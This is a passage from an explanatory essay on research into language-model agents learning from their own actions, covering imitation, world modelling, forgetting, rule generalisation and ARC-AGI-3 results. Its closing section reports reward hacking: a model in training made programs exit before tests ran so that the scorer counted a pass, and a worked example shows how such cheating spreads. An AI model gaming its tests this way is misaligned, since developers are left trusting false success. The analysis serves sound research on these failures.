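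The experiment doesn't show whether the actions had to be the model's own, because it doesn't include a comparison in which a different model proposed the alternatives and this one was trained on the results. The alternatives also branch off from the expert's path by only a single step. Unlike DAgger, the method doesn't follow the learner through a series of mistakes, so it can't teach the model much about situations several errors away from the recordings.

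Zhang and colleagues continued training with reinforcement learning on three of the tasks. Models that had learned from early experience always ended up performing better than those that had only imitated. A model trained with reinforcement learning without first imitating did worst on all three tasks, and its training was unstable. This supports Patel's view that imitation gives later learning a better starting point.

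#### Adding predictions to reward

*ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar idea during reinforcement learning itself. While the model trained on rewards, it also learned to predict the result of each action and to infer which action had caused a given change. This extra training used the same interactions, so the agent didn't need to collect more.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, this raised success from 72.8% to 77.4% in ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.0% in WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 2.8 and 2.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. Gradually reducing the weight on prediction gave the best results, presumably because a model that keeps learning to predict web pages has less capacity left for choosing among them.

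The small model completed 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks before training. After practice, it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger general model that completed 60.3% without having trained on these tasks. Practice can evidently make up for a large difference in general knowledge, at least in the environment where the model practiced.

#### Prediction alone isn't enough

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, trained a model without rewards or an expert. Suppose the model is acting as a customer-service agent, looks up an order under the wrong number and gets an error. A slowly updated copy of the model, called the teacher, is given the error message and recalculates how likely it would be to write each part of the request. The model itself, which wrote the request without the message, learns to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's while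 also learning to predict the message.

The new method raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on customer-service tasks from 27.2% to 38.7%, while GRPO with rewards reached 33.3%. A task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The new method was also ahead on AppWorld, whose tasks involve writing code to operate everyday apps.

I wouldn't conclude from this that rewards are unnecessary. In *ENVRL*, another reward-based algorithm beat GRPO by 14 points in ALFWorld with the same small model, so GRPO isn't the strongest reward-based method to compare against. The main customer-service figure allows the agent four attempts, so it doesn't measure how reliable the agent would be with a real customer, where it gets only one attempt.

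The most interesting result is what happened when Guo and colleagues removed parts of the method:

| Training | Tasks solved (customer service) | Feedback predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 32% |
| Predicting feedback only | 20.1% | 37% |
| Learning from the teacher only | 29.4% | not given |
| Both | 38.7% | 73% |

A model that learned only to predict became slightly better at predicting and worse at acting. It may have lost some of its ability to act while it practised writing error messages, so the result may not support Reading 3. In AppWorld, prediction-only training reduced task completion from 17% to 6% without improving predictions, which fits that explanation better than Reading 3. In either case, training on what actions cause helped only when combined with training on which action to take. Zhang and colleagues also included both, following world modelling with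 imitation.

All these methods need an environment where mistakes do no lasting harm. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) points out that web agents may submit or delete things irreversibly, and that robots wear out. Early experience also requires a program to return to the same point and try another action. That is easy in a simulated shop, but a real shop would ship an order each time the program tried a purchase.

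### Forgetting, and rules that change

Training on a new task can damage what a model already knows. In the interview, Sutton calls this bad generalisation and says that nothing in the usual training procedure prevents it. There is some evidence that models forget less when they learn from their own attempts.

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared models trained on a new task by reinforcement learning with models trained by supervised learning. When both had reached the same level on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended closely on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from its original ones.

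To see why this favours a model's own attempts, suppose a question has two equally good answers. The model already gives the first 30% of the time, and the second once in a thousand. Reinforcement learning will nearly always strengthen the first, because the model hardly ever tries the second. But if the demonstrations use the second, supervised learning has to change the model a great deal to teach it an answer that is no better.

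The researchers also built training examples by hand for a small image task, choosing correct answers that stayed as close as possible to what the model already did. A model that learned passively from those examples forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. So acting helped because of the data it produced, and someone who knew enough could supply equally good data without having the model act.

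Training a model on data it generated does not guarantee that it will keep its general knowledge. Guo and colleagues tested this knowledge after training. Their own method and GRPO left the score on a hard knowledge test almost unchanged, but an earlier method that also learned from the model's own actions lowered it from 34.4% to 31.0%.

#### When a king is worth 13

Tianzhe Chu and colleagues examined a different kind of generalisation in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). A model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The model's success rate under the new rule started at 11.5%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%, while training on written solutions instead lowered it to 3.4%. The model trained on solutions had apparently learned to count a king as 10 even when the instructions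 gave it a different value.

The problem could lie more in the solutions than in learning from them. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, also from 2025, Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues varied the instructions during training and included step-by-step reasoning. Supervised models then handled changed rules about as well as models trained by reinforcement learning. Lampinen and colleagues' agents needed varied recordings for much the same reason. If a king is always worth 10 in the training data, a passive learner can fit the data without using the rule.

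### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, appears to test whether models can learn by acting. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends partly on how many actions it takes compared with them.

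According to the foundation, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among leading models at release, 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

The models' parameters stay fixed while they play, so these scores are evidence against the view that a language model can't adapt to what its actions reveal. That view looked much more plausible in March. But the scores don't show where the ability came from. Opus 4.6 and Astra come from different companies and differ in both their pretraining and how they later learned to act. Some example games are public, so developers could also have trained on them or on similar ones.

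The harness makes the comparison even harder. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, the foundation also tested it with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context, and it scored 99.9%. The model was not trained between the two results, so the 37-point difference comes from how well it could keep track of what it had already found out.

To separate the effects, a developer would have to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, using the same harness both times and games unlike any in its training. Companies save copies of their models during training, so this test would probably be fairly inexpensive for them.

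### Learning to please a faulty scorer

Feedback teaches a model whatever earns the reward, whether or not the developer wanted it. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model being trained on programming tasks had learned to pass the tests without solving the problems. For example, it made the program exit before the tests ran, which the scorer counted as a success.

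A trick like this can spread quickly even if the model rarely tries it at first. Suppose the model cheats on one attempt in a thousand and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass 10% of the time. The developer keeps the attempts that pass and trains the model to reproduce them. If the honest pass rate stays the same, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by ten, so the model cheats on about half of its attempts after three rounds and 91% after four. The overall pass rate rises each round, so the model appears to be improving.

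Silver and Sutton hope that rewards based on measured results will be harder to game than those based on human opinions, and they suggest that user feedback could correct a faulty reward. Such feedback should help with mistakes that users notice. Most users would object if a fitness assistant rewarded for step counts suggested attaching the tracker to a dog, but fewer would object if a recipe assistant rewarded for tasty sauces kept adding butter.

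An agent that learns from outcomes without a reward doesn't need a scorer, but outcomes can also mislead it. Zhang and colleagues mention web forms that appear to go through even though some entries are wrong. An agent that books a flight for the wrong day sees the same confirmation page as one that books the right flight, so if it learns only from that page, it will wrongly conclude that it succeeded.
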